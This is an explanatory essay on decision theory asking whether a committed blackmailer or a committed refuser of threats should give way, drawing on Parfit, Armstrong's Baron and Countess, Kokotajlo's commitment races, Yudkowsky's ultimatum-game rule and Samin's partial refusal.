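# Committed threateners against committed refusers: does either side have priority?

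## What happens when a threatener and a target have both bound themselves

One piece of advice from game theory and decision theory is to be the sort of person who never gives in to threats, because a blackmailer who expects a refusal gains nothing by threatening. This assumes that blackmailers consider how their victims will respond before deciding whether to threaten them. A blackmailer could instead bind himself to threaten his victim whatever she is like, and to carry out the threat if she refuses. If she has bound herself to refuse whatever he does, he will threaten, she will refuse, and he will carry out the threat. Writers on the subject disagree about which of them should have given way, or whether either should have.

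Suppose a newly elected mayor has damaging secrets, and many people in the city plan to blackmail her. On a public livestream, she has a hypnotist implant the suggestion that she will never give in to blackmail. Suppose also that nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. The would-be blackmailers give up, and because the method works, every new mayor copies it. Some years later, a candidate is about to win an election. He knows that the local crime boss has damaging information about him, but he isn't worried, since he will see the hypnotist on his first day in office. On election night, he receives a video of the crime boss being hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor, even if the mayor has been hypnotized never to give in.

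The mayor can still keep his appointment. If he does, he will refuse to pay, the crime boss will publish, and both men will end up worse off than if the mayor had paid. Cancelling the appointment and paying looks sensible, but partly because the crime boss acted first. If the mayor had gone to the hypnotist a week earlier, and the crime boss had known it, making the video would have been foolish.

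### Threats, policies and commitments

The dispute rests on Derek Parfit's distinction between warnings and threats. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considers someone who says that he will do X unless you do Y. This is a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. A reader of Samin's essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gave the example of a bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage. The bank is only giving a warning, because repossession will suit it once the payments stop, and anyone who makes a policy of ignoring such "threats" will fare badly.

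The word "blackmail" ordinarily covers threats whether or not the threatener would lose by carrying them out. A stranger who threatens to sell your letters to a newspaper is a blackmailer, but if he loses nothing by the sale, he has issued a warning in Parfit's sense, and your refusal does nothing to make the sale unattractive. Refusal also can't make carrying out the threat a loss for someone who enjoys the harm itself. Such people raise separate problems, outside the dispute about commitments. In every case from here on, carrying out the threat is a loss for the threatener.

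A policy is a rule for what an agent will do in each situation, such as "refuse every threat" or "refuse unless the other person is under hypnosis". A commitment fixes in advance what an agent will do, even if it would later prefer otherwise. Pruss (2015) imagines a blackmail victim named Patrick, who always chooses whatever act has the best effects from that point on. Patrick would do well to adopt a policy of refusing blackmailers. But he can drop the policy later, and once someone is blackmailing him, dropping it has better effects than keeping it, so he is as open to blackmail as before. This is why the mayors needed a hypnotist and a public announcement would not have been enough.

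Pruss then sketches a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function, the numerical measure of how much it wants each outcome. This is one way to picture what hypnosis does, but it can be confusing, because a crime boss who now wants to publish might seem to lose nothing by publishing. All payoffs below therefore measure what each party cared about before it bound itself.

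The dispute about commitments also assumes transparency, meaning that each side can see the other's policy. Parfit calls people transparent when they cannot deceive others, and he asks his readers to imagine that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made everyone transparent. Two computer programs that can read each other's code come closest to this. People are only partly transparent, though Parfit thinks that even partial transparency makes the argument relevant to real life.

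### Why refusal deters

The running example comes from Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, and the Baron himself threatens to reveal it unless she pays. Exposure would cost each of them 100. Payment moves 10 from the Countess to the Baron. If he makes no threat and she pays nothing, both stay at 0. (Armstrong's payoffs also cover a Baron who takes the money and talks anyway, for −90 to him and −110 to her. Neither party has any use for that outcome, and it plays no part in what follows.)

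If the Baron has not bound himself to anything, his demand for money fails. When the Countess refuses, he can reveal the affair and lose 100 or keep quiet and lose nothing, so he keeps quiet, and the Countess can foresee this. To use the secret, he must bind himself to reveal it if she does not pay. Parfit calls a person who always carries out his threats a threat-fulfiller. A Countess who decides each case as it comes will pay a threat-fulfiller, because she loses 10 by paying and 100 if the affair is revealed. The Baron knows this, so he makes the threat and collects the money.

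Now suppose the Countess binds herself to refuse, and the Baron sees that she has. If he makes the threat, she will refuse, and he will have to reveal the affair and lose 100. He loses nothing by staying silent, so he makes no threat, and the Countess never has to act on her commitment. Parfit's answer to threat-fulfillers in a transparent world is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him.

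If the Baron is certain that the Countess will refuse, the size of his loss hardly matters, because a loss of 1 would deter him as surely as a loss of 100. The size matters when he is unsure. If he thinks she will pay with probability *p*, his expected gain from threatening is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 91 percent. So a Countess who he knew would refuse even one threat in ten would deter him.

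Her position is still odd. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, lists blackmail among the standard examples of situations in which it would be better to be irrational. Once the Countess has been threatened, refusing looks like folly, because she gives up 100 to save 10. But the Baron sends his threats to women who would give in.

### Why refusal does not deter everyone

Parfit's threat-fulfiller has bound himself only to carry out any threat he has made. He does not make threats when he believes that making them would be worse for him. He therefore still has to decide whether to threaten, and the Countess's commitment works by changing that decision. We can call him a responsive threatener, meaning one who threatens only if he expects this target to give in.

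The crime boss in the video is a committed threatener. He has bound himself to threaten, and to carry out the threat, whatever the target's policy is, so the mayor's hypnosis cannot change what he does. Parfit nearly described this case in 1984, when he remarked in passing that a slaveholder who rules an island by bomb threats had "foolishly" failed to threaten that he would ignore any change in his slave's dispositions.

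A committed refuser is a target that has bound itself to refuse every threat, including those from committed threateners. A selective refuser refuses responsive threateners but gives in to committed ones, reasoning that nothing can now stop them. The payoffs below for each pairing use Armstrong's numbers and assume that each side can see the other's policy. The threatener's payoff comes first.

| | Target who pays everyone | Selective refuser | Committed refuser |
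|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive threatener | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Committed threatener | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

In the two right-hand columns, the Countess does equally well as either sort of refuser against a responsive Baron. Against a committed Baron, she loses 10 as a selective refuser and 100 as a committed refuser. So if the kind of Baron she will meet is already settled, committed refusal never does better than selective refusal and sometimes does far worse. Anyone who defends committed refusal has to argue that it affects which kind of Baron she meets, because fewer people will make themselves committed threateners if targets refuse them too.

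The value of the Baron's commitment depends on the Countess in much the same way. If he binds himself to threaten, he gains 10 if she is a selective refuser and loses 100 if she is a committed one, so binding himself is worthwhile only if he expects her to adjust to it.

Suppose the Baron and the Countess each pick a policy, and neither wants to change it after seeing the other's. If we leave out the target who pays everyone, two pairings meet this condition. In the first, the Baron is a committed threatener and the Countess pays. He would lose his 10 by becoming responsive, and she would lose a further 90 by refusing. In the second, the Countess refuses everyone and the Baron stays responsive. He would lose 100 by committing himself, and she would gain nothing by changing her policy. The Baron prefers the first pairing, because he gets paid, and the Countess prefers the second, because he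 leaves her alone. The payoffs don't determine which pairing occurs.

### Two commitments made in ignorance

The worst outcome occurs when each side binds itself without knowing what the other has done. The Baron commits to carrying out his threat because he expects the Countess to see his commitment and sensibly pay. The Countess commits to refusing because she expects the Baron to see her commitment and sensibly leave her alone. Each would be right about an opponent who was still free to respond, but both are already bound. He threatens, she refuses, he reveals the affair, and both lose 100.

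Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo adds that how much each party has learned about the other when it binds itself is what matters, and that clock time is only a metaphor for this. If a Countess commits on Monday and a Baron commits on Friday without having heard the news, they will still crash.

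The Baron and the Countess could not both have looked at what the other would do before committing. If his policy is to work out what she will do and then respond, and hers is to work out what he will do and then respond, neither calculation ever finishes. At least one of them has to settle on something without waiting for the other. Each would like to be that one, since whoever waits and adapts ends up with the stable pairing that is worse for them.

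DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point against people who think that a sound policy of refusal solves the problem. They assume that the other side will choose its policy as a best response to theirs. But they themselves decline to respond to the other side's policy, for fear of exploitation, and the other side may reason the same way. If both agents keep their decisions independent of each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the argument for refusal gives no assurance that they will.

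### The question of priority

After a collision, each party can see that it would have done better by adapting to the other. The Countess would have lost 10 instead of 100 if she had been a selective refuser, and the Baron would have lost nothing if he had stayed responsive. The question is then which of them made the mistake.

Here, one side's commitment has priority if the other side, reasoning well, should adapt to it and not the reverse. Nobody in this dispute defends blackmail, but however wicked the Baron's conduct is, that doesn't settle which side has priority. The question is whether good reasoning favours one of the two stable pairings. Should a Countess who knows that committed threateners exist be ready to pay them, or should a Baron who knows that committed refusers exist give up on becoming a committed threatener?

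There are three answers. The first is that refusal has priority even against a committed threatener, because a Baron who bound himself in the hope of being paid would not have done so if he had expected to get nothing. Samin argues along these lines. The second is that whoever commits first has priority, because the other side must then respond to a commitment it can't change. The third is that neither side has priority, because any reason for the Countess to bind herself to refuse is equally a reason for the Baron to bind himself to threaten. If so, two agents could both reason well and still end up at −100 each.

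## The view that refusal has priority

The argument for refusing a committed threatener starts from the point when he is still deciding whether to bind himself. A week before the election, the crime boss had not yet been hypnotized or made the video. He went to the hypnotist because he thought a mayor who saw the video would pay. If he had expected every mayor to refuse regardless, he would have stayed at home, because hypnosis would only have obliged him to publish at a loss. So his decision to bind himself depended on how he expected mayors to treat people who are bound, just as an ordinary blackmailer's decision to threaten depends on how he expects his victim to treat threats.

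Anyone who accepts the usual reason for refusing threats also has a reason to refuse the crime boss. Threats are worth making only if people pay, and committing yourself to a threat is worth doing only if people pay committed threateners. A selective refuser pays them because nothing can now change what they will do. That is true by the time a committed threatener reaches her, but fewer would come if she didn't pay them, and any blackmailer who hears about her exception knows he has to commit himself first to get paid.

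In his replies to readers of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin treats anyone who binds himself because he expects some people to give in as making an ordinary threat, even if he never thought about the person he ends up threatening. On this view, the crime boss need not have studied this particular mayor. This widens the rule but weakens the argument for it. A boss who was relying on mayors in general would have paid little attention to what one mayor would do, so one mayor's refusal does little to discourage him. The argument works only if enough targets refuse, and how many is enough depends on how common each kind of commitment is.

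### Two Barons

Refusing everybody has an obvious drawback, because some people would threaten the Countess whatever she did, without anyone having planned it. Suppose a branch falls on the Baron's head and leaves him with an unshakable compulsion to demand money from the Countess and reveal the affair if she refuses. He never considered whether she would pay. If she refuses him, she loses 100 instead of 10 and deters nobody, since her policy doesn't affect whether such accidents happen.

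A reader of Armstrong's story about the Countess proposed a rule that allows for this. The Countess refuses anyone who would leave her alone if she had absolutely committed herself to refusing, and she pays anyone who would threaten her even then. A Baron can exploit this selective refusal by going to a hypnotist, so the reader added that she also refuses anyone who turned himself into an unstoppable threatener because she pays unstoppable threateners. She therefore gives in only to irrational blackmailers "who were never deliberately modified into such by anyone".

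The short version and the long one differ slightly. Suppose the Baron's mother had him hypnotized as a child so that he would grow up to support the family by blackmail. He didn't modify himself, so he might collect under the long version, but not under the short one. Suppose instead that a stage hypnotist gave him the compulsion as a joke, with no thought of money. Under the short version, the Countess should refuse him, although refusing him deters nobody. The reasoning behind the rule supports a rule in between, which is to pay a person who would threaten even a committed refuser, provided nobody made him that way for gain.

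This rule requires the Countess to look at the Baron's past. The injured Baron and a hypnotized Baron could make the same demand in the same words, each certain to reveal the affair if she refuses. If nobody else will ever hear what she does, paying has the same consequences in both cases, and so does refusing. Someone who looks only at consequences from now on must therefore treat the two men alike. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" for this sort of agent, which does not care whether its present options result from someone's malicious past behaviour. He calls such agents cowards because they adjust to whatever incentives other people have set up. The Countess who follows the reader's rule is not a consequentialist in this sense.

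Defenders of refusal agree that the Countess can't undo the Baron's hypnosis by refusing him. They think her refusal matters because the Baron could have foreseen it when he was deciding whether to see the hypnotist, and most Barons who foresee it will not go. But if the Countess adopted her rule last night, and nobody could have predicted that she would, then it had no influence on a Baron who bound himself last week. A defender can reply that the Baron was betting on how she would reason, and should have expected her to reason well.

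The rule also covers a way around Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat becomes a warning if carrying it out is no longer a loss for the person who makes it. So a Baron might have himself altered to enjoy scandal, then truthfully tell the Countess that he will be happy to reveal the affair if she doesn't pay. Samin responds by asking how the Baron came to enjoy scandal. He says that people who reason well pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts them does it to get rent from someone else. But he adds the condition that nobody has altered the landlord to make it look this way, and if somebody has, he counts the result as a threat.

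### Demanding six dollars out of ten

The best-known reply to committed threateners requires no knowledge of their past. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who invented timeless decision theory, one of several theories on which it can be rational to refuse threats even after someone has made them. *Ultimatum Game* describes his example, a standard bargaining game in which an experimenter offers two people $10. One of them, the Proposer, suggests how to divide it. If the other, the Responder, accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once.

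Replying to Kokotajlo's essay, Yudkowsky considered an opponent who demands $6 and will leave both of them with nothing unless he gets it. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would meet the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent would then get slightly less than $5 on average, when he could have had $5 for certain by asking for it.

The same calculation works for larger demands. If someone demands *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, Yudkowsky meets the demand with a probability just under 5/*d*. The averages below use exactly 5/*d*.

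| Demand | Chance of meeting it | Demander's average | Other player's average | Other player's share if he always gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

The demander never averages more than $5, so he has no reason to make an unfair demand. When he does make one, the other player averages less than if he always gave in, but more than if he always refused, which would get him nothing.

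Yudkowsky adds that his opponent can't escape this by committing earlier, because the chance that a demand succeeds depends only on its size. A demand for $6 succeeds slightly less than five times in six, whether the opponent committed to it a week ago or a thousand years ago. So Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed.

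Yudkowsky also has a more general reason to suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. In a race to commit, the agent that thinks less can commit sooner, so the less capable agent may get $9 and leave the more capable one with $1. He says he invented timeless decision theory out of a similar suspicion about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He didn't believe that two perfectly rational players who knew this about each other would have to betray each other, so he looked for an alternative. Such a suspicion is a reason to look for a better rule, but it doesn't show that one exists.

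Someone who wanted only to discourage unfair demands could refuse them more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. One of Samin's readers suggested accepting an offer of any fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction. A Proposer who offers $4 out of $10 would succeed 40 percent of the time, and his best offer would be an even split. Samin agreed that this works but pointed out that it wastes a lot of money. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair offers as often as possible without making them profitable for the Proposer. That means accepting $4 about 83 percent of the time instead of 40, and $1 about 55 percent of the time instead of 10.

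It helps to accept unfair demands often when they are honest mistakes. Samin took the rule from *Planecrash*, Yudkowsky's serial story in which children learn to divide twelve sweets this way. Older children explain that a refusal isn't retaliation. Someone who asks for seven sweets may sincerely believe that he did more of the work. The children accept a demand for seven slightly less than six times in seven. For a demand of eight, they go a little further below the break-even point, so that asking for eight gets slightly less on average than asking for seven.

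Two people who sincerely disagree about fairness will still sometimes lose the whole $10, about one time in six if one thinks his fair share is $6 and the other thinks it is $5. Another of Samin's readers worried that this could get much worse outside the Ultimatum Game, where people bargain over many things at once and their ideas of fairness may be far apart. The rule could then be almost as bad as never giving in, unless people changed their ideas of fairness after enough refusals. But someone who revises his idea of fairness whenever others refuse him may be exploitable again. For dealings with strangers who are very unlike you, Samin advises against revising it, especially towards an uneven split.

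Yudkowsky's reply doesn't depend on the players meeting again, and his theory isn't unique in this. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that "rationally irrational" behaviour can evolve in the Ultimatum Game through commitment, without repeated interactions, and that it matches what people actually do better than the standard game-theoretic solution does. This supports the claim that a disposition to refuse can benefit the refuser overall, but it doesn't show that such a disposition would survive against equally stubborn Proposers.

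### Partial refusal

Samin's essay extends Yudkowsky's rule from dividing money to threats in general. His main example is a version of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each loses 100. If one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Samin suggests the fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2.

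Suppose your opponent has committed himself to going straight. According to Samin, you should swerve with a probability of 97 percent. Your opponent then averages 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, and he would have done better to accept the coin toss. You average about −4, which is worse than the −1 you would get by always swerving but much better than the −100 from never swerving.

The Countess can do the same thing with the Baron, who breaks even if she pays with probability 10/11. If she pays with a probability just below that, he loses slightly on average and would have done better to leave her alone. This is partial refusal, which means giving in with a probability just low enough that the threatener gains nothing by threatening.

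Against a Baron who is already bound, she pays ten times in eleven and loses 10, and refuses one time in eleven and loses 100. Her average loss is 200/11, or about 18.2, per threat. She accepts about 8 more in losses per threat than if she always paid so that the Baron can't profit by binding himself. Committed refusal would cost her 90 more per threat than always paying, and would make binding himself a much larger loss for the Baron than it needs to be.

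The Countess loses little here by refusing only some of the time. Revealing the affair would hurt the Baron badly, so she can cancel his gains without refusing often. If he had less to lose, she would have to refuse more often. The next table changes the Baron's loss from revealing the affair and leaves everything else the same.

| Baron's loss if he reveals | Highest safe chance of paying | Countess's average loss |
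|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 55 |
| 100 | 91% | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10.9 |

In the top row, partial refusal is hardly different from refusing every time. So partial refusal helps the Countess most against a Baron whose threat would ruin him as well as her, and least against one who could carry it out with almost no harm to himself.

She also has to know what he would lose. Suppose she believes he would lose 100 by revealing the affair, when he would really lose only 50. If she pays ten times in eleven, he gains about 4.5 on average and will be glad he bound himself. The Baron therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much he would suffer. The Countess can protect herself by using the lowest figure she finds believable. If that figure is 50, she pays five times in six and loses 25 on average when threatened. If she has no idea what he would lose, no probability of paying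 is safe. Samin likewise concludes that you should simply refuse if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

Samin's readers raised another difficulty by asking what happens if the other person can make a second offer. Suppose the Countess rolls a die for each demand, and the Baron has bound himself to ask twice and to reveal the affair only if she refuses both times. She refuses both times only once in 121, so he averages about 9.1, nearly as much as if she always paid. To prevent this, she has to roll once for the whole threat and keep to the result, however many times he asks.

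This is harder to arrange in ordinary bargaining, where people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer. The reader who raised the problem suggested refusing every unfair offer that follows a refusal. But an opponent could then demand $9 and, if refused, propose an even split. If the demand for $9 succeeds half the time, the opponent averages $7. Samin's solution is to refuse the first offer, explain your policy, and make clear that a random refusal ends the negotiation. The reader objected that a seller might come back because his other buyer had dropped out, and that a buyer who can't tell this from a bargaining tactic must either turn away honest sellers or risk being exploited.

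Partial refusal is also a commitment. When the die comes up against paying, the Countess can still save 90 by paying anyway, and if the Baron expects her to do that, the die has no effect on his decision. She therefore needs the hypnotist as much as a committed refuser does. Samin disagrees because he thinks an agent with the right decision theory can simply do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do.

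### Stones and boulders

Samin also discusses a "stone" with the word "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs you know. He says you should ignore how the stone works inside and give in with the same probability as you would to anyone else who made the same demand. This applies even though refusing seems useless, since the stone will do the same thing whatever your policy is. He says people who do this will face far fewer such threats.

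One of Yudkowsky's readers raised the case of a rock with "$9" painted on it. If an intelligent player sees that the demand will never change, he accepts the remaining $1, and the rock's owner gets more than he does. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the player accepts the demand with a probability just under 5/9, so the owner averages slightly less than $5 and gains no advantage from using the rock.

Another reader asked about real boulders. You will surely swerve if one rolls towards your car, and also if you meet a charging animal too stupid to have thought about your policy. But then it seems that threateners should make themselves look like boulders or animals. Samin replied that you should swerve if swerving doesn't affect how many boulders come your way, but not if somebody created the boulder to influence you.

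This reply makes the boulder's origin matter, whereas in his essay he says to respond to the demand and ignore what lies behind it. The two policies lead to different results for the injured Baron. If the Countess looks only at his demand, she refuses him one time in eleven and loses 18.2 on average. If she looks at how he came to make it, she pays and loses 10. Looking only at the demand means she loses a little more to people who could never have been deterred, but looking behind it requires her to find out who they are.

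A threatener can also distance himself from his threat. One reader pointed out that companies already do this with customer service staff, who have no authority to discuss terms and whose job is to send people away empty-handed. Another reader answered that one should respond to whoever sent the staff. On this view, someone who makes himself as unresponsive as a rock for a single encounter, and enjoys the money afterwards, was not really unresponsive.

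Asking who benefits is a good way to find the person behind a messenger, but it doesn't settle every case. The injured Baron also keeps the money, yet refusal could not have deterred him. The Countess needs to know whether anyone created the threat because they expected her, or people like her, to pay.

### Telling the Barons apart

A practical objection is that the Countess may not be able to find out how the Baron became committed. A Baron who has been to the hypnotist can bandage his head and claim that a falling branch hit him. If she believes him, she pays, so the rule protects her only from Barons who don't deceive her.

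The objection is weaker when the Baron has a lot to lose. Suppose she refuses every Baron whose disguise she sees through and pays the rest. A disguised Baron then gains on average only if he fools her more than ten times in eleven, so she can deter him by seeing through about one disguise in ten.

She will also mistake some genuinely injured Barons for impostors, refuse them, and lose 100 each time instead of 10. Someone who is quick to suspect impostors will do this often, and may lose more than she saves.

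Partial refusal avoids the problem, because she treats everyone alike and a disguise gains the Baron nothing, but it means she also refuses one injured Baron in eleven. If she has any evidence about the Baron's history, she can do better by combining the two methods. For example, suppose she can recognize half of the impostors and wrongly suspects one injured Baron in ten. She pays everyone she doesn't suspect, and refuses those she does suspect with a probability of slightly more than 2/11. Impostors then face refusal slightly more than one time in eleven, which makes the disguise unprofitable. Injured Barons face it only about one time in 55, and her average loss when she meets one falls from 18.2 to about 11.6. So even an unreliable test of where the threat came from is worth using, as long as it flags impostors more often than injured Barons.

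These figures assume that the test stays as good as it was, but people who want her money will try to defeat it. In a discussion below his essay, Kokotajlo considers a similar defence, in which an agent checks each situation for signs of exploitation and refuses to act when the signs are strong enough. He says its success depends on whether adversaries can find cases that the check misses. An adversary that could simulate the agent in detail might try out stories about branches until one worked. Kokotajlo doubts that this is a serious objection, since someone facing such a powerful opponent is probably in trouble anyway.

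A harder case is a threatener whom nobody made, but who exists because threats work. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* includes anger and vengefulness among the traits that commitment can help explain. Suppose that some people inherit a temper that makes them issue ruinous threats and carry them out, and that the temper spread because their ancestors' victims usually gave in. Under the reader's short rule, the Countess should pay these people, because nobody deliberately modified them. But the reason for the rule was that paying produces more threateners, which it does here too. If she follows that reason rather than the rule's wording, she should refuse them, even though none of them ever made a choice that her refusal could have changed.

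It isn't clear how the rule should apply to this. One could restate it so that the Countess refuses any threatener who exists because people like her pay, whether through a choice, an upbringing or natural selection. That fits the rule's purpose better, but it makes her task much harder, because she would have to know whether the Baron's ancestors had children because people like her paid, as well as whether he has been to a hypnotist.

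### Rules without a theory

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, a relative of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, objected that Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game. Dai said he didn't know how to generalize the reasoning or build it into a decision theory, even informally. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others who had worked on it seemed to be stuck at roughly the same point.

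A decision theory, unlike a good answer to one game, should derive what the Countess should do from a description of her situation. Yudkowsky's rule tells her what to do only after someone has specified that $5 is the fair share, or that the Baron's gain from threatening should be zero. If the rule also depends on the past, someone must specify which facts about the Baron's history count as a decision to exploit her. She and the Baron would disagree about these things, and the rule doesn't derive them from anything more basic.

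Under an updateless theory, an agent acts on the policy that would have been best before it learned which situation it was in, so the Countess can refuse a Baron even after discovering that he is bound. But which policy would have been best depends on which Barons she expected to meet. It may have been to pay if she expected mostly injured Barons, and to refuse if she expected mostly Barons who were watching to see whether hypnosis works. The theory therefore doesn't give refusal priority in every case unless something else guarantees that threateners respond to refusal.

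Samin's readers raised the same problem. One asked whether he could formalize the theory well enough to derive his results mathematically, and another recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party, about a year earlier, that this was an open problem. Samin replied that he would be moderately surprised if the existing theories preferred a different policy from his, but he didn't offer a derivation.

Dai also suggested, without claiming to know, that the true answer might be quite different from Yudkowsky's. Perhaps everyone should try to win commitment races by being as clever as possible and quickly making the best commitments they can while limiting the damage, or should mix racing with trade and cooperation. But if a clever agent can sometimes win by committing early, then giving way to a committed threatener is not always a mistake.

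Kokotajlo was more sympathetic to Yudkowsky. He agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, and said that his own warning was about consequentialists, who do not reason in Yudkowsky's way. He was less confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in this sense. He pointed out that experts asked today what rationality is will usually say that agents should respond to the incentives in front of them.

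DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable agents would settle on Yudkowsky's rule of rejecting unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he points out that the rule solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other side adapts to it, and the Baron may be as unwilling to adapt as the Countess is.

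Yudkowsky accepted much of Dai's criticism. He agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties he thought a solution would need, to rule out proposals that seemed naive to him. He added that he had no good way of deriving the solution from first principles.

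## The view that whoever commits first has priority

Someone without a rule for refusing committed threateners may prefer the simpler answer that the Countess should pay any Baron who bound himself before she did. A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* put it as "Who precommits first wins." The reader argued that once the Baron is bound, the Countess gains nothing by binding herself to refuse, because he will carry out the threat anyway. Her commitment helps only if she makes it, and he hears about it, before he threatens her. Likewise, the Baron should leave her alone if he learns that she is already bound.

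### The Baron's four tactics

The model behind this view comes from Yudkowsky, although he argues for refusal. He presented it at a workshop at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, and Armstrong wrote it up as he understood it.

In the model, the Countess either pays or doesn't. The Baron chooses a tactic, a list of what he will do in each case. Whether or not she pays, he can reveal the affair or keep silent, so he has four tactics. The outcome in which he takes the money and talks anyway now matters, because two of his tactics would produce it if she paid. The Baron's payoff is listed first.

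| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals: −90, −110 | Silent: 0, 0 | Doesn't pay |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals: −90, −110 | Reveals: −100, −100 | Doesn't pay |
| Not-a-word | Silent: 10, −10 | Silent: 0, 0 | Doesn't pay |
| Blackmail | Silent: 10, −10 | Reveals: −100, −100 | Pays |

The Baron needs to predict the Countess, who is trying to predict him. He avoids a seemingly endless loop by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that the Countess already knows he has adopted it. If she faced an anti-blackmailer, she would keep her money, and they would both end up at 0. If she faced a blabbermouth, she would also keep her money, since paying would only add 10 to her losses, and they would both end up at −100. If she knew he would never say a word, she would have no reason to pay. Only the blackmail tactic makes paying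 her best choice, so he adopts it and collects 10.

Armstrong points out that the Baron could threaten to reveal the affair, burn down his own palace and boil himself in tar, and the result would be the same as long as he could bind himself to do it. The Countess is certain to pay, so he never has to carry out the threat. But under partial refusal his losses matter a great deal, because she sometimes refuses.

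Armstrong later wrote the Baron and the Countess as short programs. The Baron's program checks whether the Countess would accept his behaviour as a fixed fact. If so, it runs her program once for each of his tactics and picks the one that gives him the highest payoff. The Countess's program works out his tactic, by running his program if necessary, and then picks the reply that is better for her. Each program predicts the other correctly, but Armstrong warned that they would do badly against other kinds of opponent and might never finish running.

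### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron can choose his tactics based on what the Countess does, but she can't do the same. He correctly predicts that she will treat his tactic as a fact she can't influence.

Armstrong finds the same position in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Omega, a being that predicts people accurately, puts a million pounds in a box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects you to take a second one as well. Omega's choice depends on yours, but you can't make yours depend on whether Omega follows this rule, so you have to accept the rule and decide how many boxes to take.

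Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other. If the Countess had it too, she would choose her tactic assuming that the Baron would adjust to it, while he correctly believed that she was adjusting to his. Armstrong admits that he simplified his argument for this so much that it is "a lie", because the accurate version would be tedious. For example, the Countess can imagine the Baron choosing differently, provided they both know this will never affect what she does.

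The Baron can also be the one threatened. In one of Armstrong's examples, the Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, threatens to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the Archduke has the superior vantage over the Baron, the Baron has to treat this threat as settled, so he leaves her alone.

Yudkowsky objected to Armstrong's essay. He said the workshop had concluded only that a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed, not that every Countess can be. A Countess could decide not to pay whatever the Baron does, and if this sends the Baron's calculations into an endless loop, that isn't really her problem.

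Armstrong agreed that he had described the conditions under which a Countess can be blackmailed. He still thought that a Countess in the inferior position couldn't reason her way out of it, because if she could stop treating the Baron's tactic as fixed, she had never really been treating it that way.

Both points are correct. Now suppose we reverse the roles, so that the Countess chooses a tactic and the Baron accepts it as a fact before deciding whether to threaten her. If she is someone who pays, he threatens her and she loses 10. If she is someone who always refuses, he stays silent and she loses nothing. Using his shortcut, she therefore becomes someone who always refuses. The winner depends on whose tactic the other accepts as a fact, and the model doesn't determine whose that is.

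Another reader thought "epistemic" was the wrong word, because the Countess may know the Baron's program as well as he knows hers. If he can still blackmail her, the fault must be in how she makes decisions. Armstrong replied that nobody yet had a decision procedure that reliably responded to offers but not to threats, so if lacking one was a defect, every procedure people could then design was defective.

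### Whether there is a moment of committing

One of Armstrong's readers objected that nobody can commit first, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation. If the Countess refuses the Baron on Friday, then on Monday she was already an agent that would refuse him on Friday. She can discover this or tell other people about it, but she doesn't make it true at any particular moment.

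Someone else replied that agents can rewrite their code, which is roughly what the crime boss did when he went to the hypnotist. The critic answered that we should still look at the original code, because it determined whether the agent would rewrite itself and what it would become, and that the new code matters only as evidence about the old. This answer suits the defenders of refusal, who want the mayor to respond to the crime boss as he was before the hypnosis.

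The critic then asked about a case called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega gives you a large sum only if it predicts that you would have handed over a small sum on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the small sum. A reader defending the idea of committing first said he would pay, because he had considered himself committed to this sort of thing for a couple of years. The critic asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, long before he had committed to anything. He said it wouldn't, because only when he learned about the mugging mattered.

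He understood "who precommits first wins" in the same way. The Baron wins if he can make the Countess learn about his commitment before she can commit herself. Committing earlier helps him only if, once she has heard about his commitment, making an exception for him seems rational to her. If it doesn't, she was in effect committed already.

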